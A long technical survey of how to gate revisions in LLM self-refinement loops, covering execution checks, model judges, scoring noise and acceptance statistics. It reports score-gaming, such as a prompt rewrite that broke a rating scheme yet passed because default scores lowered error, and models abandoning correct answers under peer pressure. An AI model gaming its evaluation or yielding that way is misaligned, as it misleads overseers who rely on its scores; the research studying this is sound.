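A scorer has more evidence when a computer can run the output. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, a model translates a logic, scheduling or planning problem into a formal specification, and a program called a solver finds the answer. The solver reports an error if the specification won't run. If the specification runs but leaves out one of the problem's constraints, the solver returns a wrong answer without reporting an error.

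The repair system in that paper, DRAGO, therefore adds more checks. It verifies that the specification uses its declared terms consistently, reruns the solver with some requirements removed to locate conflicts, and checks details such as the number of objects against the problem statement. It accepts a rewrite only if the rewrite runs, keeps the required structure and has a strictly lower total weight of faults. It also blocks suspicious shortcuts, such as relaxing the problem to get a better result. Checks based only on wording carry no weight and can't trigger a rewrite by themselves, which avoids the kind of false rejection that GuardedRepair's noisy warnings caused.

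Across five benchmarks and four models, DRAGO broke 1.3% of the initially correct specifications. When the same model diagnosed faults and rewrote the specification without these checks, it broke 11.8%. DRAGO's average accuracy was also 8.7 percentage points higher. The two methods also differ in how they find faults, so the acceptance rule can explain only part of the improvement.

Results on ordinary code also favour running the output. *Self-Refine* relies on a model's own criticism, and *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* describes how that goes wrong on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The critics reported flaws in working programs, and the reviser added bugs while trying to fix the supposed flaws. The method didn't reliably raise the share of problems solved and often lowered it. Using a smaller model as the critic made this worse, and it raised the total cost because the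 loops ran longer.

*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares this kind of criticism with feedback from execution. Seven models wrote programs for three Python benchmarks, and each method then revised the same programs once. Self-Refine lowered correctness in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 8.07 points, and raised it in four. Self-Debug, which runs the program and gives the model the results, raised correctness in 16 combinations, by up to 9.57 points, and left it unchanged in the other five. It rarely broke a correct program, probably because a model is less likely to change a program when the results show that it passed.

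### What tests miss

Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to write. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a bug in a program that decodes position messages. The right repair was one check that enough data remained before the program read a status value. The model added six checks across four read operations. If a message had only two or three bytes left at a certain point, one of the new checks made the program skip reading the time field without advancing past it, so the program read part of the time as the status and recorded a wrong position. Every test still passed because none used a message cut short at that point.

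A gate that ran this test suite would accept the revision, because the draft failed a test and the revision passed them all. The new bug would then reach the user in place of the old one. If the model had also written the tests, the problem could be worse, since a test can contain the same misreading of the task as the program.

Suppose a gate uses one pass-or-fail test and keeps the original when both versions get the same result. A test that is too lenient will mostly cause this gate to reject fixes, because a wrong draft and its repaired revision may both pass. A correct draft and its damaged revision may also both pass, but then the tie protects the draft. A test that is too strict is more dangerous to correct drafts. It can fail a correct draft for its format, then pass a damaged revision that happens to have the expected format, so the gate accepts the damage. If the gate instead accepts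 revisions that tie, a lenient test can also let damaged revisions through.

*Veritas* (2026) found both kinds of defect in programs that score well-known benchmarks for AI agents. Running the official scorer confirmed that it accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one for 27 of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Of 158 suspected defects that survived a second model's attempts to refute them, 91 made the scoring too lenient and 29 made it too strict. On another benchmark, τ²-bench, the scorer for 33 of 146 tasks correctly failed an agent that did nothing, but passed one whose result was close but wrong. A damaged revision usually differs only slightly from its draft, so a builder should test a test suite on near misses like these before relying on it.

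### A different model as the scorer

No program can check whether a contract summary gives a fair account of the repair clause, so a builder may need a model to score it. Using a different model from the reviser may reduce shared mistakes by less than the builder expects. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

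Song tested how well models find planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five deliberate errors. Claude and three models from other developers then reviewed them. A review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

This doesn't show that the mixture itself helped. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, since the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude, because the program that counted matches compared reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English.

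Which second model is used seems to matter more than whether it differs from the first. Song scored each reviewer by F1, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, Claude in a new session 28.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap, light model, 24.0%. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude was not statistically significant. Claude did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%) and much worse on documents (24.5% against 42.1%). No reviewer was reliable enough to serve as a gate on its own, and even the best pair missed 65 of the 150 errors.

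A different model also raises false alarms of its own. In Song's classification, 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer wrongly flagged a real tool or feature as nonexistent. Such a gap could lead a gate to accept a breakage, because a revision that deleted the unfamiliar feature might score higher than the correct original.

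### The same model as the scorer

Using the reviser as the scorer is cheap and needs no second supplier, but models may favour their own writing. Guey and Bougault (2026) summarise the evidence from 2024 in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. Panickssery and colleagues found that models recognise and prefer their own text. Wenda Xu, Guanglei Zhu and colleagues found in *Pride and Prejudice* that self-refinement amplifies this bias in translation, constrained writing and reasoning.

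How self-preference affects a gate depends on who wrote each version. If a model scores its own revision of a person's draft, self-preference favours the revision. If the model wrote both versions, a constant preference for its own text adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. But a preference that grows with each round of refinement would inflate the scores of later versions more than those of earlier ones.

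Guey and Bougault tested the opposite worry, that a model might reject good corrections to its own draft. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a given word. When a draft broke an instruction, they found an edit that the program confirmed would fix it without breaking any other checked instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family also judged the edit, in a new conversation and without knowing who had written the draft.

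Across 85 drafts from four mid-range models, the writers rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there is no sign that writers were more reluctant to accept edits. Guey and Bougault say they can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points with this sample. The other models' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they judged, while the writers' rates stayed between 13.7% and 17.5%. A writer could therefore seem more willing to accept edits only because the model it was compared with was strict.

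Writers named a fault in 38 of the 39 edits they rejected. One complained that adding a required name had spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. The checking program had no rule about rhyme, so the objection may well have been sound.

This is reassuring about false rejections on simple, checkable instructions. The test couldn't measure false acceptances, because every edit in it was good. Frontier models and judgements of style or argument, where self-preference has been clearest, also remain untested in this setting. A scorer without any self-preference can still miss an error it would make itself.

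A model may review its own work better in a new session, but the evidence is mixed. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared Claude's reviews of the same 30 pieces in different sessions. A second review in the conversation that produced the work had an F1 score of 21.7%, while a review in a new session scored 28.6%, a statistically significant difference. But a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, which is not significantly different from the new session. Song had first reported a clearer advantage for new sessions, then withdrew that claim after excluding one run whose records might not have been genuine model output. The lower score seems to come from reviewing again with the first review still in context, which also happens when a revision loop runs in one conversation.

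### Scorers that flag less after a repair

Earlier content in a conversation can also change how strict the scorer is. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three open-weight models to check solutions to maths problems. Human annotators had confirmed that every step was correct in 465 of these solutions, so any error a model reported there was a false alarm. In some runs, the conversation already contained a finished audit and repair of a different problem, while in the control runs it contained an unrelated task of similar length.

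The earlier repair reduced false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the control. To test whether the models had become more accurate or only more lenient, Mazaheri and Mazaheri also gave them 929 solutions that contained errors. The models became less inclined to report errors in all 15 combinations. Their ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones did not improve significantly in any combination, though the test for that was only half as sensitive.

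The table gives the rates for the main prompt wording. Here the comparison is with an audit that had no earlier conversation.

| Model | Right solutions flagged, before → after | Wrong solutions flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 90.8% → 90.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 90.1% → 88.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 96.9% → 95.7% |

The leniency was useful here because the models had been flagging too much. One of the researchers examined 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 plainly wrong. With reasoning switched on, the two Qwen models already flagged only about 6% of correct solutions. The earlier repair lowered this by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, but overall accuracy didn't measurably improve.

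The finding may not hold for every scorer. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two Gemma models in advance because instructions to be stricter or more lenient barely affected them, and one of the two flagged slightly more after a repair. They did not test closed models or any subject other than mathematics.

In a revision loop that runs in one conversation, the scorer audits the draft before the repair and the revision after it. It is an inference from these results, not something the experiment tested, that the second audit may then look better even if the revision is no better. Ministral's rates give an idea of the size. Suppose the draft and the revision are both right, and the model flags the draft with probability 69.1% and the revision with probability 62.6%. If the two verdicts are independent, then

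revision looks better: 0.691 × (1 − 0.626) = 25.8%

draft looks better: (1 − 0.691) × 0.626 = 19.3%

If the scoring were equally strict both times, each figure would be 21.4%. The gate would therefore accept more revisions that had achieved nothing. It would also miss slightly more damaged revisions, because Ministral failed to flag 4.3% of wrong solutions, up from 3.1%.

The shift may be larger in a real loop, where the first audit has usually found an error. When the earlier audit had reported an error in an incorrect solution, Ministral's false alarms fell by another 4.1 to 5.9 points. The two Qwen models showed no consistent further drop.

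Removing the conversation is safer than trying to adjust the second score for it. The direction of the shift seems to depend on what the conversation contains, so subtracting a fixed amount won't correct it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite a much larger study by Temkit, with 84,088 calls to 12 models, in which a negative conversation made later judgements more negative.

### Auditing both versions alike

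The safest way to use a model as the scorer is to have it audit the original and the revision in exactly the same way. The following rules are inferred from the studies above, and no experiment has tested them together in a gate.

1. **Use a fresh context for each audit.** Give the scorer the task, the source material and one version of the output. Leave out the drafting conversation, the critique and any earlier scores.
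2. **Use the same prompt and settings.** If the draft's score came from the trigger's prompt, score the draft again with the prompt that will judge the revision.
3. **Don't label the versions.** Remove words such as "original" and "improved", along with any notes on what the reviser changed.
4. **Swap the order.** If the scorer sees both versions at once, ask twice, with each version first once. Accept the revision only if it wins both times, and treat a split result as a tie.

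A scorer can start with a fresh context and still be given the task. Song found that hiding the original request from outside reviewers changed their F1 scores by between −0.2 and +3.0 points, but didn't test whether these differences were more than chance. Those reviewers were looking for faults within the text, whereas a scorer judging a contract summary needs the contract to see that the summary leaves out the notice period.

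The instructions should also leave out what will happen after the audit. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri told the Qwen models about a future task, such as repairing the solution, the models became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones in all 13 comparisons where the change was significant.

The evidence on labels is mixed. In a small pilot by Guey and Bougault, models accepted good edits at almost the same rate whether they were told the draft was their own (44.3%) or another model's (43.5%). Song cites a result from debates between models, where removing the speakers' identities reduced one measure of bias from 0.608 to 0.024 for one model. Neither result concerns the labels "original" and "revised", which show the scorer which version is supposed to be better and can be removed with no downside.

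Comparing the two versions in both orders guards against a known bias in model judges, which can favor whichever version comes first or second. This doubles the number of comparisons, but it isn't needed if the scorer reads one version at a time.

These rules throw away some useful information, because the critique often describes the exact fault the revision was meant to fix. A builder can keep that information by turning it into a question for both audits. If the critique was that the contract summary had the wrong deadline, the scorer can check the deadline in both versions without learning which came second.

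## Allowing for noise in the scores

Even if a gate audits both versions the same way, one can score higher by chance, because a model scorer may give the same text a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small models scored the same answers to 29 questions 50 times. Real differences between questions explained 55.3% of the variation in the scores. The other 44.7% came from the models giving the same text different scores. If one answer gets a 9 and another an 8 on a single run, that is therefore weak evidence that the first is better.

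*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a loop much closer to a gate, in which a model repeatedly revised its transcription of a table. For each of 39 tables, a judge scored eight versions three times each. The three scores agreed for 68.6% of the versions, but differed by 25 points for one version. The top-scoring version, or set of tied versions, was the same all three times for only 16 tables.

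The amount of noise depends on the task. In *ListQA* (2026), a model marked lists of facts five times, and 86% to 90% of the answers got the same score every time. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the most consistent judge in *Rating Roulette* (2025) gave the same verdict three times in only 61.3% of cases. A builder can measure a scorer's noise by running it several times on a few dozen typical texts.

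### How often a worse revision wins by chance

Suppose a revision is truly 0.5 points worse than its draft, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which is roughly the size of a typical error. Assume that the errors average zero, follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent of each other. The measured difference between the two scores then averages −0.5, and its standard deviation is

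√(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71

A revision that is truly 0.5 points worse than the original will still score higher if noise raises the measured difference by more than 0.5 points, or 0.71 standard deviations. A gate that accepts any rise in score will therefore accept about 24% of such revisions.

Scoring each version four times and averaging halves the standard deviation of each score to 0.25. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of 0.35, and the worse revision scores higher than the original only about 8% of the time.

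Averaging removes only the errors that vary from run to run. If the scorer rewards smooth prose every time, or is more lenient after a repair, the average will contain the same error. As *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) says of models that mark essays, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Much of the variation in that study came from the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero makes scores more repeatable but not more accurate.

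### The winner's curse

Many loops write several revisions and keep the best. Suppose the gate knows the draft's score exactly, and only the revisions' scores are noisy. One revision that is truly 0.5 points worse then passes about 16% of the time. If there are five such revisions with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.84⁵ = 58%

If the draft's score is as noisy as the others, the chance rises from 24% for one revision to about 55% for five. The increase is limited because all five comparisons share the error in the draft's score.

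The highest of several noisy scores is probably high partly by luck, so it tends to overstate how good the winner is. This effect is called the winner's curse. The gate has a similar effect even with only one revision. In the 16% case, the revisions that pass look about 0.26 points better than the draft on average but are really 0.5 points worse. A log of accepted revisions would therefore show steady improvement while the text was getting worse.

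### Tests that use many items

Most research on this problem concerns loops that revise something a model uses for many tasks, such as its prompt instructions, a reusable skill or a whole system. These loops can test each version on tens or hundreds of questions. A gate checking a revised contract summary has only one text to score, so the methods from this research don't transfer directly.

Such loops usually use greedy acceptance, which keeps a new version if it gets more test questions right than the old one. The alternatives compare the two versions on each question. They ignore questions that both got right or both got wrong, and count the rest as wins or losses for the new version.

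McNemar's test gives the probability that a lead at least this large would arise if every win or loss were a coin toss. For five wins and no losses, the probability is 1 in 32, or 3.1%, which is within the usual 5% limit, but for six wins and one loss it rises to 6.25%.

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) turns the comparison into a betting game. The test starts with one unit of money and bets half its money on the new version at each question where the two versions differ. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the new version as soon as the money reaches 20 units, and rejects it if the questions run out first. Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

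If the new version is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds however often the gate checks the total, so the gate can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary test can exceed its 5% false-positive rate if someone keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good.

Select-then-confirm splits the questions in half. The gate picks the best candidate on one half, then accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The luck that helped the candidate win the first comparison doesn't help it in the second.

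A Bayesian gate combines the measured gain with what the builder already knows about similar revisions. If past revisions have usually done harm, a small measured gain is more likely to be luck, so the gate lowers its estimate of the true gain. It accepts the revision only if that estimate is still above zero.

### PACE on small models

Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school maths problems while another model proposed edits to their instructions. In one experiment, the instructions began with a deliberately harmful line, so removing it was one large, known improvement among many doubtful edits. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them produced no real gain on a separate set of questions. PACE accepted only the real improvement, as did an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions. This suggests that most of the benefit there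 came from comparing results question by question.

In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied from run to run. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, 72% to 100% of them false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made almost no changes.

PACE also lost some real gains. When Shawn reduced the planted improvement to about 18 points, greedy acceptance captured all of it, while PACE captured 14 points on average. The 5% limit also applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept up to five on average.

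### What happened over whole runs

Hu and Tang (2026) compared all these rules in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Their loops revised one-sentence instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving GSM8K problems. In each round, a model was given the current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a fixed set of questions, often only 16, and either kept the current instruction or replaced it. Hu and Tang measured the true effect on 600 questions that the loop never used.

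The loops needed protection from bad revisions. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task.

Hu and Tang first tested single decisions, with a fresh set of questions for each. The table gives the average true change in accuracy per decision, in percentage points. "Tuned" means they chose the strictness of McNemar's test from earlier pilot runs. They also used those runs to set the Bayesian gate's expectations.

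| Rule | 16 questions | 128 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | +0.50 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| McNemar, 5% limit | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | +0.55 |
| McNemar, tuned | +0.19 | +0.64 |
| Bayesian gate | +0.28 | +0.66 |
| Always choosing correctly | +1.40 | +1.61 |

With 16 questions, the Bayesian gate did best. It beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision where both could be compared, though it was statistically indistinguishable from the tuned McNemar test. Its advantage came mostly from accepting fewer versions. It replaced the incumbent in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. The versions it did accept were harmful 59% of the time, about the same as for greedy acceptance (58%). With 128 questions, its advantage over greedy acceptance shrank to 0.08 points and could have been chance.

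The advantage disappeared in complete runs that reused the same questions in every round. Hu and Tang fixed the plan for these runs in advance and repeated each one eight times. The table shows the average true gain over the starting instruction after 20 rounds, with 16 questions. The Qwen2.5 model in the second column had 7 billion parameters, and the other Qwen2.5 models had 1.5 billion.

| Rule | TREC | TREC, larger model | Banking77 | GSM8K |
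|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | +13.7 | +14.0 | −0.6 | +1.5 |
| McNemar, 5% limit | +6.3 | +1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm | +15.8 | +7.6 | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| Bayesian gate | +12.4 | +11.5 | +0.5 | −4.3 |

Averaged over the four columns, the Bayesian gate scored 2.1 points lower than greedy acceptance, and select-then-confirm scored 1.6 points lower. Either difference could be due to chance, but neither rule shows any sign of an advantage. McNemar's test missed most of the available gain on TREC, where it accepted three changes in 16 runs, compared with 41 for greedy acceptance.

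PACE wasn't part of these planned runs. With 16 questions it would rarely accept anything, because it needs at least eight more wins than losses. In smaller exploratory runs, a related betting test accepted nothing on TREC with 16 questions. With 64 questions, it gained 16.0 points, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance.

The results contradict Shawn's less than they seem to. Shawn's first experiment offered one improvement large enough to pass even a strict test, and his second offered almost nothing to gain. TREC offered several moderate improvements, and a strict test with 16 questions rejected many of them. But the loss of accuracy that Shawn saw under greedy acceptance did not recur in Hu and Tang's planned runs.

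Scoring on more questions helped more reliably than a stricter acceptance rule, at least on TREC. With 256 questions instead of 16, greedy acceptance gained 24.2 points with the smaller model and 20.4 with the larger one, but scoring took 16 times as much computation. On GSM8K there was no clear benefit. These results all come from short instructions for fairly small models, on tasks with answers that a program can mark.

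### Why reusing the questions breaks the guarantee

McNemar's test and PACE guarantee their error rates only for a single candidate chosen beforehand and tested on fresh questions. If the gate picks the best of four candidates and tests it on the same questions at the 5% limit, the chance of accepting a revision that is no better than the original can approach 20%, because any of the four could have scored well by chance.

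Reusing the same questions across rounds adds a different problem. By the second or third round, the incumbent holds its place partly because it happened to suit those questions. Wins and losses against it are then no longer equally likely, even if the new version is equally good. The new version may also have copied the features that happened to suit the questions. The test can therefore be stricter or more lenient than its stated limit, and it is impossible to tell which from the loop's own scores.

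Reusing the same questions is likely to cause what Hu and Tang call lock-in, where a lucky score keeps an incumbent in place over a better version. Suppose an incumbent with a true accuracy of 60% scores 75% on the reused questions. A new version with a true accuracy of 65% may score 65% and lose. Any challenger without the same luck has to overcome the incumbent's inflated score. This protects the loop from some harmful changes, which may be why greedy acceptance did better in complete runs than in single decisions, but it can also preserve an incumbent that won by luck.

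In the later rounds with 16 questions, luck had inflated the incumbent's score by 13.6 points since the start. New versions that replaced a selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 the noise model would predict for fresh questions. Lock-in should produce this smaller overstatement, but Hu and Tang don't claim to have proved the mechanism.

Using fresh questions every round would prevent lock-in, but it did worse in a small test by Hu and Tang. In three TREC runs with 64 questions, the loop made 33 changes instead of 16 and gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. When most new versions are harmful, each fresh set of questions gives another harmful version a chance to win by luck.

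Whichever rule a loop uses, its own score is a poor measure of progress. GEPA, an established program for improving prompts, reported gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77 when it started from a good prompt and had 16 questions for choosing between versions. The real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend using separate questions to choose a winner and to measure its performance. Hu and Tang found that comparing the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, though a single estimate was still typically wrong by about 6 points.

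### Fresh batches in Prompt2Skill

Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Skill*, avoid some of this reuse by collecting new questions as the loop runs. Their system writes a skill, a page of instructions that a model reads before doing a task. In each round, it studies the model's failures, proposes several edits, and requests about 120 fresh questions from public datasets. The current skill and every edited version answer the same questions. If w is the number of wins and l the number of losses, an edit must have more wins than losses and satisfy

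(w − l − 1) / √(w + l) ≥ 1

With 10 wins and 4 losses, the result is 1.34, so the edit qualifies. With 8 wins and 5 losses, the result is 0.55, so the system keeps the current skill. If several edits qualify, the one with the largest lead replaces the current skill.

After the last round, the system compares the starting skill with every skill it accepted, on questions it set aside at the beginning and hasn't used since. It can then return an earlier skill if later edits turn out to be harmful.

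The acceptance test is lenient. Ni and colleagues say that it isn't a 5% significance test and doesn't adjust for the number of edits or rounds. An edit that makes no difference would pass up to about 16% of the time, and more often if the system picks the best of several. For spreadsheet tasks, the system requests only ten fresh examples, so three wins and no losses are enough to pass.

Prompt2Skill's skills raised average accuracy by 10.8 points over plain prompting, but most of that gain may come from the instructions themselves. A better comparison is with SkillOpt, which accepts any edit that raises the skill's score on a held-out set. With the same data and starting skill, Prompt2Skill scored 48.7% to SkillOpt's 45.8% on one question-answering task and 82.5% to 81.3% on another. The two systems differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the acceptance rule.

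### When there is only one text to score

A gate for a contract summary has no set of 120 questions on which to count wins. It could have a judge compare the two versions 120 times and apply McNemar's test to the votes, but a significant result would show only that this judge tends to prefer the revision. A checklist gives several results per text, but they are too few and too often dependent on each other for a 5% limit to mean much either.

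The winner's curse does apply here, and so does the idea behind select-then-confirm. After choosing the highest-scoring of several revisions, the gate can score it again and accept it only if the new score also beats the draft's. In the example with five worse revisions and an exactly known draft score, this cuts the chance of accepting a worse revision from 58% to about 9%.

Lock-in can also happen, because many gates score the incumbent once and store the result. If a draft worth 6 gets a lucky 7, the gate will reject revisions worth 6.5. Rescoring the incumbent on every pass and discarding the old score removes that luck, but gives each new revision another chance to be accepted by accident. A sensible compromise is to rescore the incumbent on each pass and use the average of all its scores so far, though nobody seems to have tested this.

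A builder who has already run the revision step on labelled cases can also use the Bayesian approach. The labelled run gives the average true effect of a revision and how much that effect varies. If both the effects and the scoring errors follow a normal distribution, the gate should accept a single revision when

measured rise > −(average effect) × (variance of the measured difference) / (variance of the true effects)

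Suppose revisions lower quality by 0.5 points on average and their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5. With one score per version, as in the first example, the variance of the measured difference is 0.5, and the gate should require a rise of 1 point. With four scores per version, the variance falls to 0.125 and a rise of 0.25 points is enough. If revisions neither help nor harm on average, the formula gives a threshold of zero, so the gate should accept any rise.

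### What a stricter test costs

The table compares a revision that is truly 0.5 points worse with one that is truly 0.5 points better, under the same assumptions as before.

| Scores per version | Rise required | Worse revision accepted | Better revision refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2% | 76% |
| 4 | any | 8% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 50% |

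Requiring a larger score increase always lets through fewer harmful revisions and refuses more good ones. With one score per version, a gate that limits false acceptances to 2% refuses three-quarters of the good revisions. With four scores per version, it refuses only a quarter at the same 2%. Extra scoring is therefore usually worth the money when good revisions are valuable. If the drafts are nearly always right and breaking one would be serious, a builder may accept the high refusal rate and save the money.

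## Harmful corrections that score better than the original

Stricter rules and repeated scoring protect a gate against luck. Neither helps if a damaged revision earns a higher score every time. For any revision,

measured rise = true change + (scorer's error on the revision − scorer's error on the draft)

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score that is off by a constant still ranks outputs correctly. The gate fails when the scorer's error favours the revision by more than the revision's quality has dropped. If a revision makes a summary 1 point worse and the scorer overrates it by 2 points relative to the draft, the measured score rises by 1 point, however many times the audit is repeated.

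### A wrong reference

In their chemistry study, Polat and colleagues also asked models for band gaps. A material's band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, measured in electronvolts (eV). The checker compared each answer with a database of band gaps calculated by an approximate method called PBE-DFT, which gives values 1 to 2 eV below experimental ones. The models tend to report experimental values, and of the 116 answers the checker flagged as errors, 107 (92%) were correct experimental values.

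The researchers didn't run a comparison gate on these answers, but we can easily work out how one would behave. Suppose a material's measured band gap is 3.4 eV, but the database lists 1.9 eV.

1. The draft says 3.4 eV, which is right.
2. The checker finds a difference of 1.5 eV and triggers a revision.
3. The system shows the model the database value and asks again. The model answers 1.9 eV.
4. The gate scores both versions against the database. The draft is off by 1.5 eV and the revision matches exactly, so the gate accepts the revision.

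A margin wouldn't prevent this, because no revision could score better than an exact match. Repeated scoring wouldn't either, because the lookup returns 1.9 every time. The log would show a large improvement, because 34.6% of the band gaps were wrong when judged by the database alone, and "correcting" them all would bring that figure to zero.

Polat and colleagues reached zero without changing any answers, by accepting a value that matched either the calculated or the experimental figure. They recommend recording in advance what kind of value each reference is, and never replacing an experimental value with a calculated one. With that rule, the draft in the example passes and doesn't trigger a revision. If something else triggered one, the two values would tie, and a gate that keeps the original on a tie would return 3.4 eV.

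The looser rule doesn't accept every wrong answer. For formation energies, the two kinds of value differ by only 0.11 eV per atom on average, and accepting either made only nine more answers count as correct. The rule does weaken the check when a question is specifically about a measured value, so the question should state which kind is required.

When a reference is wrong, the disagreements with it often form a pattern. Here, several models' outputs differed from the database in the same direction and by similar amounts. A builder who read a few dozen flags before turning on automatic correction would probably notice this.

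Labels derived from human feedback can be wrong too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that rewrote a model's instructions, mostly for reviewing contracts, and kept a rewrite if the pass rate on test cases didn't fall. A program converted reviewers' feedback into labels, and it marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the record. As a result, it labeled one contract "compliant" even though the mandatory tax clauses were missing. The model correctly reported the omission and was marked wrong for it, so the loop deleted the tax rules from the instructions. This change made the model's output agree better with the label but made the model worse at reviewing contracts.

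In another of Wahi's loops, the fault was in the scoring program. The loop was tuning instructions for a model that rated code from 1 to 5, and one rewrite replaced the whole marking scheme with a placeholder. The model stopped returning ratings in the expected form, so the program recorded a 3 for each missing rating. Because 3 is close to the average human rating, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the gate accepted the rewrite. Only a human audit caught the mistake. An output that the scorer can't parse should fail rather than receive a default score.

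### A scorer that knows no more than the reviser

Most tasks have no reference to look up, so the scorer has to rely on a model's knowledge. When a model changes its answer to a question, the change does harm only if the first answer was right. To block harmful changes and keep the others, a gate has to determine whether the first answer was right, which is close to the original problem of answering the question.

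Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, states this as a formal result and measures how well models can make the judgement. The result covers every answer that a model changes. Hu calls a change harmful if the first answer was right and beneficial if it was wrong, so any signal that separates the two groups also separates right first answers from wrong ones, and does so equally well. (The beneficial group includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which repair nothing but cost nothing to accept.)

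The models changed their answers because of peer pressure, not self-correction. In the main experiments, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Hu then gave each model a short, constructed summary in which a panel of peers disagreed with its answer. The summary included no argument or evidence, and the model answered again after reading it. For example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly said that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, but switched after reading that three peers had chosen the reverse.

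Hu grades each signal by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the measure that Vasudev and colleagues used for their critic. The curve plots the share of harmful revisions a gate would catch against the share of beneficial ones it would wrongly block, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random harmful revision gets a more suspicious score than a random beneficial one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

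| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best available measure of the model's confidence, across six model families | 0.64–0.89 |
| Probe of the model's internal activations, simple version | about 0.61 |
| Probe of the model's internal activations, best version | 0.81–0.83 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.53–0.71 |
| The model's stated reasons for changing its answer | 0.46 |

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, so a builder can use one only with an open model. The 0.46 in the last row comes from 452 changed answers and is no better than chance. But the classifier in that row only used which words the explanations contained, so the result is weaker evidence about a scorer that follows the reasoning. Combining three confidence signals didn't beat the best single one, and neither did taking more samples.

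An AUROC of 0.83 may not be good enough for a gate, as the next table illustrates. The table shows a hypothetical case, not data from Hu. In this case, the signal follows a bell curve of equal width in each group, and the threshold is set to block 95% of harmful revisions.

| AUROC | Harmful revisions blocked | Beneficial revisions also blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 95% | 79% |
| 0.83 | 95% | 62% |
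| 0.89 | 95% | 46% |
| 0.96 | 95% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 5% |

Hu's confidence gate produced results similar to those in the upper rows. It blocked 95.3% of harmful revisions, but only by also blocking most of the beneficial ones, and it did no better than a simple threshold on the model's confidence.

Hu also tried to raise or lower the models' confidence in their own answers by adjusting their activations along the direction that best tracked correctness. This changed how often the models revised, but within the usable range, harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together. Wang-Lin and colleagues found something similar when they made a coding model less inclined to edit.

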